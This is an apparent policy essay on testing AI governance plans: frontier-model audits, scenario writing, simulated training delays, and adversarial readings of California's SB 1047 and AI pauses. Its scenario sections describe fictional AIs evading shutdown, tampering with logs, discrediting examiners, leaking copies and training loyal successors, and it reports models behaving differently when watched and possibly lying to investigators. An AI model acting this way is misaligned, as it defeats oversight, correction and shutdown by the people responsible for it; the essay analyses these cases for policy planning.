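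Checking a company against its own promises makes the assumption safer, because far more people can do that than can judge a frontier model. But a company that promises very little will easily pass the audit. The NYU center accepts that the requirement can't work unless developers publish concrete frameworks. Illinois therefore relies less on auditors and more on developers, who have an obvious reason to keep their promises vague.

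Even a skilled auditor may not be independent. In what the technology news site TNW (2026) calls the only large worked example available, the company under investigation paid for the work and supplied the AI model that the investigators used. A version of that model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model they used had lied to them.

Thirteen months remain before the Illinois audits begin, so a useful signpost has to appear well before then. Two possible signposts, with invented thresholds, are that no recognised body has published an audit standard by the middle of 2027 and that fewer than three firms have completed a trial audit by that autumn. An earlier sign is due within weeks, when the six companies that made the White House pledge have to hire their auditors. If several of them hire the same firm, the supply of auditors is probably thin.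 Six different hires would show that firms are willing to do the work, but not that they are able to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. It's a fair question, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

The shaping actions that Brundage and colleagues recommend include a multi-tier accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", like the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These periods would protect independence but reduce the number of people available in any one year, so planners might have to phase them in.

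In June 2025 a California state working group called third-party assessment "essential" and recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The state now plans a framework for third-party assessors, which an expert quoted by CIO Dive calls a first step. Ziosi et al. (2026) still list a stronger assessment ecosystem among California's needs in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report.

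NetChoice suggested that Illinois first commission a study of whether the necessary auditors and standards exist or could exist, and delay the audits until they exist. As a hedge, the study is a good idea, but the open-ended delay has the same flaw as a waiver.

Governments can also build some of their own capacity. TNW reports that the European Union set up a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, and that an alert from the panel can trigger the European Commission's powers to investigate a model. The panel is too small to replace annual audits, but its members wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract.

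Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. This would help with access, and Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also expects evaluators who befriend staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be on an AI company's staff. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator working inside a company might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

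### If the shared assumption fails

Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in the assumptions that several proposals share. More competent auditors, for example, would make four of their five proposals easier to carry out, and the government wouldn't have to decide yet which one it prefers. They also recognise that a false assumption could undermine every proposal that relies on it.

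A hypothetical example shows how large both effects could be. Suppose a country adopts four plans and needs only one to work. All four need good auditors, and there is an 80% chance that these auditors will exist in time. If they do, each plan has an independent 50% chance of working. Each plan therefore has a 40% chance overall, and the chance that all four fail is 25%. If each plan needed a different kind of specialist instead, with the same odds, the chance that all four fail would be 13%.

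If paying for training raises the auditors' chance from 80% to 90%, the risk of total failure drops from 25% to about 16%. In the country whose plans need four different specialists, the same improvement for one of them would reduce the risk only from 13% to 12%. So the CSET advice is sound, but investing in a shared assumption helps so much partly because it is so risky for several plans to depend on the same assumption.

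The alternative to strengthening the shared assumption is to add a plan that needs no auditors, such as making developers pay for the damage their models cause. If that plan also had a 40% chance of working, the risk of total failure would fall from 25% to 15%, about the same reduction as the training achieved.

The numbers don't account for how each plan leaves fewer auditors for the others. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act before Congress and the White House pledge all call for outside auditors, and all three would draw on the same small group of people. There might be enough auditors for one of these plans but not for all three. Narayanan and colleagues warn about overburdening such groups, and suggest spreading the work more evenly or attracting newcomers to the field.

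Laws can share assumptions because legislators copy them from one another. California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three similar enough to form a de facto national standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, but if developers can satisfy one state with a vague framework, they can probably satisfy all three, and comparing the results won't teach anyone much.

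A political change could make several shared assumptions false at once. Four of the five proposals give government the main responsibility for oversight, and they were written when safety was a priority for many governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A government that opposes regulation is unlikely to hire technical staff, set standards or enforce them, so those three assumptions tend to become false together. By December 2026 the White House was negotiating audit pledges, which suggests that they can also become true again together.

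Authors can also agree on an assumption that is false. Narayanan and colleagues note that their stakeholder groups may share views and even members. Similarly, four groups of authors who all expect auditors to be available may have got the idea from one another.

### Other searches for common ground

Some strategies rest on assumptions that contradict those of other strategies, so no investment can support them all. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from the debate over American strategy. People who want the United States to concentrate on frontier innovation assume that rivals will struggle to copy its breakthroughs, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The essay works through eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three uncertain questions, and looks for choices that hold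 up across them. Covering every combination is manageable because there are only three questions.

RAND has published two comparisons. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing strategy documents, sets out six archetypal strategies, and looks for "no-regret" steps that could form the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. A no-regret step has to pass a harder test than a shared assumption does, because it should be worth taking even if the plan that prompted it fails. Training auditors might pass, since insurers and government buyers could still want somebody to examine AI systems if Illinois repealed its law. Building an office to process audit reports under that law would not pass. Even a no-regret step takes money and attention that could go elsewhere.

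Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) make a much more general argument in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and propose two prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. The first is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency. The second is a global security architecture stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. If the security architecture fails, the ecosystem presumably fails too.

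This generality lets them include people whom the CSET study leaves out. All five of CSET's proposals are American. By contrast, Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a Fudan University introduction for Chinese readers, singles out the RAND report's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination. But prerequisites this broad are hard to test. Nobody could name the event that would show "meaningful agency" to be failing without first defining the term, and people would disagree again over the definition. Dewar's team had the same trouble with the Army's early modernisation plan.

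Planners could save their critics some work by listing their own assumptions. Winter and Bullock (2026) do this in *Radical Optionality* for their strategy of avoiding overregulation of AI in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. They begin with five assumptions, the first of which is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within about ten years. They also address the question of timing that CSET set aside, arguing that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late to start building capacity. Critics can therefore start by asking how the five assumptions might fail, though the list may still omit any that seemed too obvious to mention.

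Another approach is to rely on fewer assumptions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Planners wouldn't have to guess who will build AGI first, but the strategy depends on the country strengthening its defences as quickly as its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons improve, a load-bearing assumption and possibly a vulnerable one.

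## Written scenarios in which an AI plan fails

A list of assumptions shows what a plan depends on, but writing the plan out as a story also forces the writer to decide when each assumption has to hold and what people will do if it fails. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, challenges advocates to describe, step by step, a plausible future in which somebody tries their policy and the world is better for it. The project expects many proposals for governing AGI to run into trouble along the way.

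The exercise is a bit like a pre-mortem in reverse, because the writer starts from the present, aims for success and finds out whether each event would lead to the next.

### What a story can expose

The project describes six kinds of weakness. The simplest is the "applause light", a proposal that appeals to values nobody opposes and contains little else. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to write the first scene, that they have no idea who would build it.

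A story can also show that an analogy doesn't hold. Past automation created new kinds of work, so governments might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. But if AI can do all knowledge work, office workers could move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers insist on a human. The writer has to say whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will produce robots that can do the manual ones.

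Other plans stop too early, without a decision about what to do after reaching the goal. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up.

A plan can also depend on people ignoring their own incentives for no apparent reason. The project suggests asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done what serves them best, given what the others are doing. Countries that would be racing without an AI treaty will probably look for ways out of it. One reader objected that this treats governments as rational, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as a counterexample. The project had partly answered this in a footnote, accepting that people act against their own interests but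 asking writers to make the reasons explicit. A president in a story could therefore leave a treaty over an insult, as long as the writer gives that reason.

The best evidence for the method is an inconsistency that the project's writers report finding in their own work. In their draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need some way to verify that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. They say the discovery also changed their current policy priorities.

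### Liability in the wrong story

The project illustrates the sixth weakness, missing what matters most, with legal liability for AI developers. It places this policy in *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using an AI called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain risks losing control of Agent-4 if it continues, but would give up its lead by shutting Agent-4 down.

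A liability law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in this story, but it doesn't help much with that choice, because the threat of a lawsuit works only if courts and plaintiffs will still exist after the harm.

The project accepts two replies from advocates of liability. The first is that they may be worried mainly about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts survive and liability could work well. The second is that they may see liability as one useful part of a larger package. For the second reply, the project suggests finding a scenario where liability does make a difference and asking how much the main story had to change to get there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about a good deal, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both want to keep liability and neither thinks it is enough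 alone.

### The audit goal as a story

An invented scenario also shows how the audit goal could fail. In February 2028 a developer finishes its best model and gives it to an auditor for ten weeks. During the audit, the developer's engineers use the model to help build the next one, which the rule allows because nobody outside the company has access. In April the auditor reports that the model deceives its supervisors, and the regulator blocks the release. The company can still use the model internally, and its investors are impatient, so it puts the model to work full-time on research. By August it has a more capable successor that the first model helped to train.

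The table of assumptions already included a doubt about whether danger begins at release, and the pre-mortem had led the drafters to let a regulator delay a release. The story shows that such a delay can increase the danger before release, because it gives the company a reason to rely more heavily on a dangerous model internally, where the rule doesn't apply.

### Which plans fail in "AI 2027"

The project tested liability against *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a forecast. *AI 2027* states that it aims for accuracy and isn't a recommendation, but it can still be read as an account of how one plan fails. That plan is roughly to stay ahead of China and use the lead to deal with safety.

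Security fails first. China steals the leading American model's weights, the numbers a developer could use to run a copy, and nearly closes the gap. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary, says the resulting arms race motivates both countries to cut corners on safety. Monitoring fails next, because OpenBrain adopts a faster form of AI reasoning that people can't read. By the time researchers have evidence against Agent-4, the American lead, which was supposed to allow time for caution, is only about two months.

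A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep Agent-4 running. In the "race" ending it does, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and the company builds a safer model whose reasoning people can follow.

Kokotajlo has since admitted that the second ending has a weak step, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off. He thinks it would probably find some way to resist. Kokotajlo's team wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular result, scrapping it and starting again many times, and only then added a more hopeful branch. This may help explain the flaw, because a writer who already knows that the story has to end well has a reason not to look too closely at the step that makes that ending possible.

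### What if the AI resists?

In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the main changes are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind and that Agent-4 expects the shutdown and prepares for it. Several sensible plans go wrong in this scenario.

| Plan | What happens | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Have a rival company's AI test Agent-4 | Agent-4 casts suspicion on its examiner, and human experts find the results ambiguous | Before testing starts, when Agent-4 tampers with its own logs |
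| Shut Agent-4 down | The president gives the order, but copies survive abroad and Agent-4 leaks itself online | Weeks before the order, when Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy |
| Offer other countries American AI if they accept inspections | Close allies accept, but more than a dozen countries refuse, including India and Brazil | At the offer, because they would still depend on the United States |
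| Sign a treaty to halt AI development | It holds, but countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for months, and three AIs secretly divide up outer space | At the design stage, because most governments can't tell what the AI enforcing the treaty will do |

The shutdown is the most useful case because a planner could easily leave its main assumption off a list, namely that a model's developer knows about every copy. The treaty also supports the project's earlier point about verification. The author notes that the temporary measures work only because people invested in them beforehand, and that writing the scenario made such hardware research seem more important.

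The author wrote the scenario during a research training programme and acknowledges that much depends on the writer. Two other endings "ran into various problems", and the author can't say whether the final one reflects something real or a lack of imagination. The author chose the branch in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and optimistic. The scenario also changes some smaller assumptions, including how hard it is to align an AI and how competently the government reacts, so readers can't attribute every difference from *AI 2027* to the two main changes.

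Solving the technical problem of alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In another scenario from the AI Futures Project, the most capable AIs have the goals their developers intended, and an ambitious chief executive uses those AIs to seize power. Team members' estimates of the chance of such a dictatorship, if the world avoids an AI takeover, range from 2% to 20%.

### A plan its authors believe in

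In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the scenario it had been drafting. It recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the advice as slowing everything down so that the world is ready.

The project began to revise the plan almost at once. In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with domestic regulation, partly because Chinese companies copy and steal from American ones and so would slow down too. Kokotajlo took the same view in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. After a year of writing, the plan was very detailed, but the project had not settled which of its two largest steps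 should come first.

The dates may also be wrong. The interview discusses a president who faces the decision in 2028 or 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team. If they are right, that president would face the decision after AI had taken over AI research. The principle of buying time would still apply, but much of the story would need rewriting.

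### A six-week delay, in numbers

A simulation can test one step of a plan more precisely than a story can. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay.

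The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which researchers and computing power produce better AI, which then does more of the research and speeds up further progress. Its inputs include the supply of computing power and the amount by which AI speeds up research. For the speed-up, the project's November update drew on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also thought that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came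 from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

The result is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff can keep running experiments with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. If research had stopped too, the delay would presumably have been much closer to six weeks.

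Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters using the same model have estimated the effects of these waits, and others at the project have estimated the effect of a cap on computing power.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
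|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones (Lifland) |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

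The cap's figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which describes it as a rough estimate. Lifland calls his assumptions about the longer wait generous, since they apply that wait to every small model improvement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence itself. They got 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. The delays are longer than the waits because each wait slows the development of the next AI model, but they are limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Adding up the waits doesn't account for this. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day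 wait by supposing that six more generations of models remain. Six waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the simulated figure.

Gould and Bostock also compare the result with the plan's own aim, which is a fairer test than asking whether 126 days sounds long. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. But they used the project's model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't show that the model is right.

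### What the two or three days leave out

Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is about Anthropic's place in the race, while Lifland's figure is about when dangerous AI arrives. Both could be true, because a company could give up a good part of its lead and hardly change that date.

The forecast also doesn't measure the delay's stated benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows nothing down. Judging that requires examining the company's security in January. The figure is stronger evidence against the claim that the delay helps to pace the frontier, the heading under which Amodei listed it.

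One reader of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic by noting that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, even crediting the pause with two days would be too generous.

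The larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause now and try hard to negotiate one. If Amodei is right, a year's delay could be most of what the world needs, but if Lifland is right, none of the measures in the table would provide nearly enough time. The simulation estimates only how much time a policy gains, so it can't settle how much is needed.

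### Advocates on how their own plans could fail

An AI safety group could run a pre-mortem on its own strategy and publish the results. Some recent essays include parts of a pre-mortem without using the format. Larsen and Dean, for example, describe both how their plan could fail and what would have to happen before then. They write that their proposed cap on computing power would most likely be insufficient to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year this would give them to put something more durable in place.

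Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, wants a company to stop frontier training on its own and resume if nobody else follows. The plan therefore already accounts for the most obvious failure, that no competitor joins the pause. He identifies a harder problem in that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors were really following, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A planner could reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what would count as following.

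*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) is the closest thing to a pre-mortem for the whole field. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could well arrive around early 2028, and that most people doing nontechnical safety work have strategies that will fail because they won't produce results within the next 6 to 12 months. He recommends that they press AI companies directly, lobby California, or prepare to lobby Washington after a serious incident. The audit goal, with its 2028 deadline, would be too slow by his standard. But his advice depends heavily on the forecast. If superintelligence takes another ten years, people who dropped slow work such as training auditors will have made a big mistake.

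### One story among many

The usual objection to this kind of scenario is that it almost certainly won't happen. If a story has 20 steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 1% chance of happening. The details also come from somebody's beliefs. As with pre-mortems, imagining an event vividly can make it seem more likely than it is. Brookings (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on an early estimate when they rely on a single scenario.

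The AI Futures Project concedes most of this. It considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and says that writers can also become overconfident about parts they have glossed over, while readers argue about details that don't matter. It defends scenarios as a test of whether a plan is coherent. Builders bidding for a contract have to submit a blueprint. An acceptable blueprint isn't enough to win, but a builder who can't produce one shouldn't get the contract. Similarly, an advocate who can't write even one plausible future in which their policy works has a serious problem, however unlikely any particular future is.

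This is a good defence of asking advocates to write their own stories, but it works less well when a critic puts somebody else's policy into an existing story, as the project did with liability. That example shows only that liability doesn't solve the crisis in *AI 2027*. How much this should count against liability still depends on how likely that kind of crisis is.

Writing several scenarios helps planners test a goal under different conditions. GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six major uncertainties in different ways to produce the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It left out any policy response by the UK government so that officials could test their own ideas against each future. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, and the think tank asked independent experts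 to criticise them as it worked. Nobody wrote these futures around a particular policy, so an advocate who uses them can't tailor the scenario to suit one. The audit goal might be easy to meet in an AI winter, with few new models to examine, but hopeless in an explosion, when the company would have replaced a model by the time a ten-week examination of it ended.

However, a set of general futures is less likely to reveal a missing step. The AI Futures Project noticed that its treaty needed verification technology because it was trying to write the scene in which two rivals signed it. An advocate could get some of both benefits by writing the success story and then letting an opponent choose the first thing that goes wrong.

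## Adversarial readings of AI laws, pauses and export controls

Opponents of a policy often look, unprompted, for the first thing that could go wrong. In August 2024, California's legislature was close to its final votes on SB 1047, the bill that CSET's researchers later found to rely on kill switches. Chilson (2024) argued in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* that people who test AI models for misuse should test AI laws the same way. He thought this might matter even more for laws, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly, while changing a statute can take years.

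Neil Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. According to *About Neil* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a short biography, he heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which wants a political and cultural climate where new technologies can thrive. He had opposed the bill from the start.

### What each official gains

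Chilson's method comes from public choice theory, a field of political economy that studies officials' own incentives. Legislators want credit for solving a problem, and their role is largely over once the bill passes. Enforcers want to win cases, preferably against famous defendants. They can win in court, start a case that will outlast their time in the job, or persuade the company to settle. Companies that believe they obeyed the law may still settle because litigation is expensive. A red team should therefore ask what an ambitious official could try under a statute, as well as what a judge would allow.

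The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill's definition covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for, or by a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms "of comparable severity" also count.

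### A prosecutor after an accident

Chilson's first scenario is set in 2030. A security company called MobHit sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. MobHit had checked its code with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on Clod, a model made by Anthropomorphic. The prosecutor picks Anthropomorphic because it is famous and rich, then proceeds as follows:

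1. Search the safety documents that the company had to file, looking for any requirement it missed.
2. If the filings are in order, argue that $400 million is "comparable" to $500 million.
3. Argue that Clod contributed to the harm by failing to catch the error.
4. Present the harm itself as evidence that the company didn't take reasonable care.

The third step looks weakest. The bill excluded harms from software that used a covered model if the model didn't materially contribute to the software's ability to cause them, and Clod only missed someone else's error. The second step is doubtful too, because the $500 million threshold applies only to cyberattacks and crime-like behaviour, and a bug is neither. On the fourth step, a careful developer would have had a good defence, because the bill directed courts to consider the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company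 followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case under a clause that Chilson doesn't mention, which applied the bill's main penalties to any violation that caused injury or property damage, with no minimum amount. The prosecutor could then skip the argument about $500 million, find a defect in the safety protocol, and claim that it led to the crash. That link would still be hard to show if the defect concerned, say, biological weapons. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million, and the attorney general could also seek damages.

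Chilson's best evidence that enforcers behave like this is the FTC's case against Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles through a researcher who broke Facebook's terms of service. Chilson sees no evidence that this injured any user. But Facebook was already under an FTC order, which let the agency look for procedural failings, and the company settled for $5 billion. He thinks SB 1047 would have put every large developer in a similar position before any of them had done anything wrong. The case shows how useful procedural duties can be to an enforcer after a scandal. It is less clear whether the FTC abused its power, since people who care more about privacy may think it did its job.

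### An official who wants to stop AI

In the second scenario, the people running the state's Government Operations Agency want to halt new AI models even though there has been no accident. Earlier drafts required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, and Chilson thinks an official could have claimed that a certificate counted only once the state accepted it. The later version only required developers to "transmit" a safety protocol. Chilson concedes that this makes his reading harder to defend, but suggests that officials could investigate a protocol as soon as it arrived and ask a court to stop development in the meantime. They could also issue guidance that open-source release is never reasonable, or use the rules for auditors to restore deleted provisions.

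The bill's sponsors had answers to some of this. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, stressed that his bill required no licence or advance clearance from the government. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, noted that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. (Nathan Calvin worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.)

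The text supports them on several points. Developers had to "consider" the agency's guidance but did not have to obey it. Officials could change only the computing-power threshold, not the $100 million minimum, though Chilson complains that they could redefine the thresholds "without clear limits". A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community and another for the AI industry, also had to approve new regulations on which models the law covered.

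But that board is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members and could have dismissed them at will. A governor who wanted to stop AI could have replaced that majority, though the state senate would have had to confirm the new members.

Much of the disagreement is about whether courts would matter. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a reader imagined the governor ordering the attorney general to shut down the chatbot Grok over its posts, and expected the state to lose in court. By Chilson's reasoning, the state might not have to win, because the investigation alone would be costly enough.

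The example goal, an independent audit before every frontier release, is more vulnerable to this official than SB 1047 was because, unlike SB 1047, it requires clearance before release. The official can stop every release without breaking any rule by never accrediting an auditor.

### Why the bill changed

By the time Chilson wrote, legislators had already removed several provisions that worried him:

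- a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and its power to set requirements before release
- a "similar performance" test that could have reached much smaller developers
- criminal penalties
- fees on developers

According to Calvin's summary, the August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care" and limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

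Chilson thinks many of these changes answered concerns that the bill's supporters had dismissed as fanciful. However, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes some of them partly to critics' mistakes. Opponents had claimed that the bill's perjury clause could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Legislators removed the clause, even though perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false, which excludes honest errors. Critics were right, though, that one draft let a developer alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it, and that it was unclear whether companies had to be able to shut down open-source models they no longer controlled.

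A deleted clause doesn't prove that the attack on it was right, since the clause may only have become too hard to defend. Chilson's two scenarios can't have caused the August amendments, because he wrote them about the amended bill.

Some repairs had drawbacks. Anthropic had asked for the change that kept the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent, and Brookings judges that this change significantly reduced the bill's protective power. It would have kept an abusive prosecutor from suing early, but also an honest one who had discovered dangerous negligence.

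Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He mentioned neither ambitious prosecutors nor hostile officials, so the veto is poor evidence that Chilson's scenarios persuaded anyone.

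### How SB 53 differs

SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature lists late changes that narrowed the bill further, and another, from the California State Assembly, contrasts its treatment of shutdowns with SB 1047's.

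| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and implement it |
| Shutting models down | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million, cut from $10 million |

Under SB 53, the prosecutor in Chilson's first scenario would have much less to gain. The prosecutor would mainly ask whether Anthropomorphic had kept its published promises, and a false statement made reasonably and in good faith wouldn't count against the company. But, as with the Illinois law, a company can protect itself by promising very little. Legislators also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Companies instead send summaries to a state office in confidence,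 so outsiders learn less about the period before release, when the example goal also gives no protection.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 seems to apply to SB 53 too, since both bills concentrate on large developers. His stated reasons therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. SB 53 is less open to both of the abuses Chilson describes, but it is also weaker in ways that companies would have wanted even if those abuses weren't a concern.

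Chilson ended his essay by announcing a programme to red-team AI legislation and inviting people to join. No published results seem to have followed, though a small programme could have run without leaving much public record.

### How a pause might backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues against a proposed moratorium on developing more powerful AI. She distinguishes an ideal pause from the one governments would probably adopt. She assumes that only some countries would join, that they wouldn't restrict research on computer chips, and that they would end the pause badly. She describes three main ways such a pause could make a catastrophe more likely.

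| Path | Steps |
|---|---|
| Worse safety research | Researchers can't study newer models; they fall back on theory; nobody can test the theories, so mistakes survive |
| A sudden jump | Chips keep improving; governments lift the pause quickly; developers train far stronger models at once; researchers have too little time to correct faults |
| Flight | Research moves underground or abroad; less careful developers gain ground |

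For the first path, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. She thinks much of their theorising misled the field. The obvious reply is to pause later. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), which summarises a debate that included her essay, describes a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to work with. A pause today would leave them with far more capable models than GPT-4, the best they would have had if a pause had begun in 2023.

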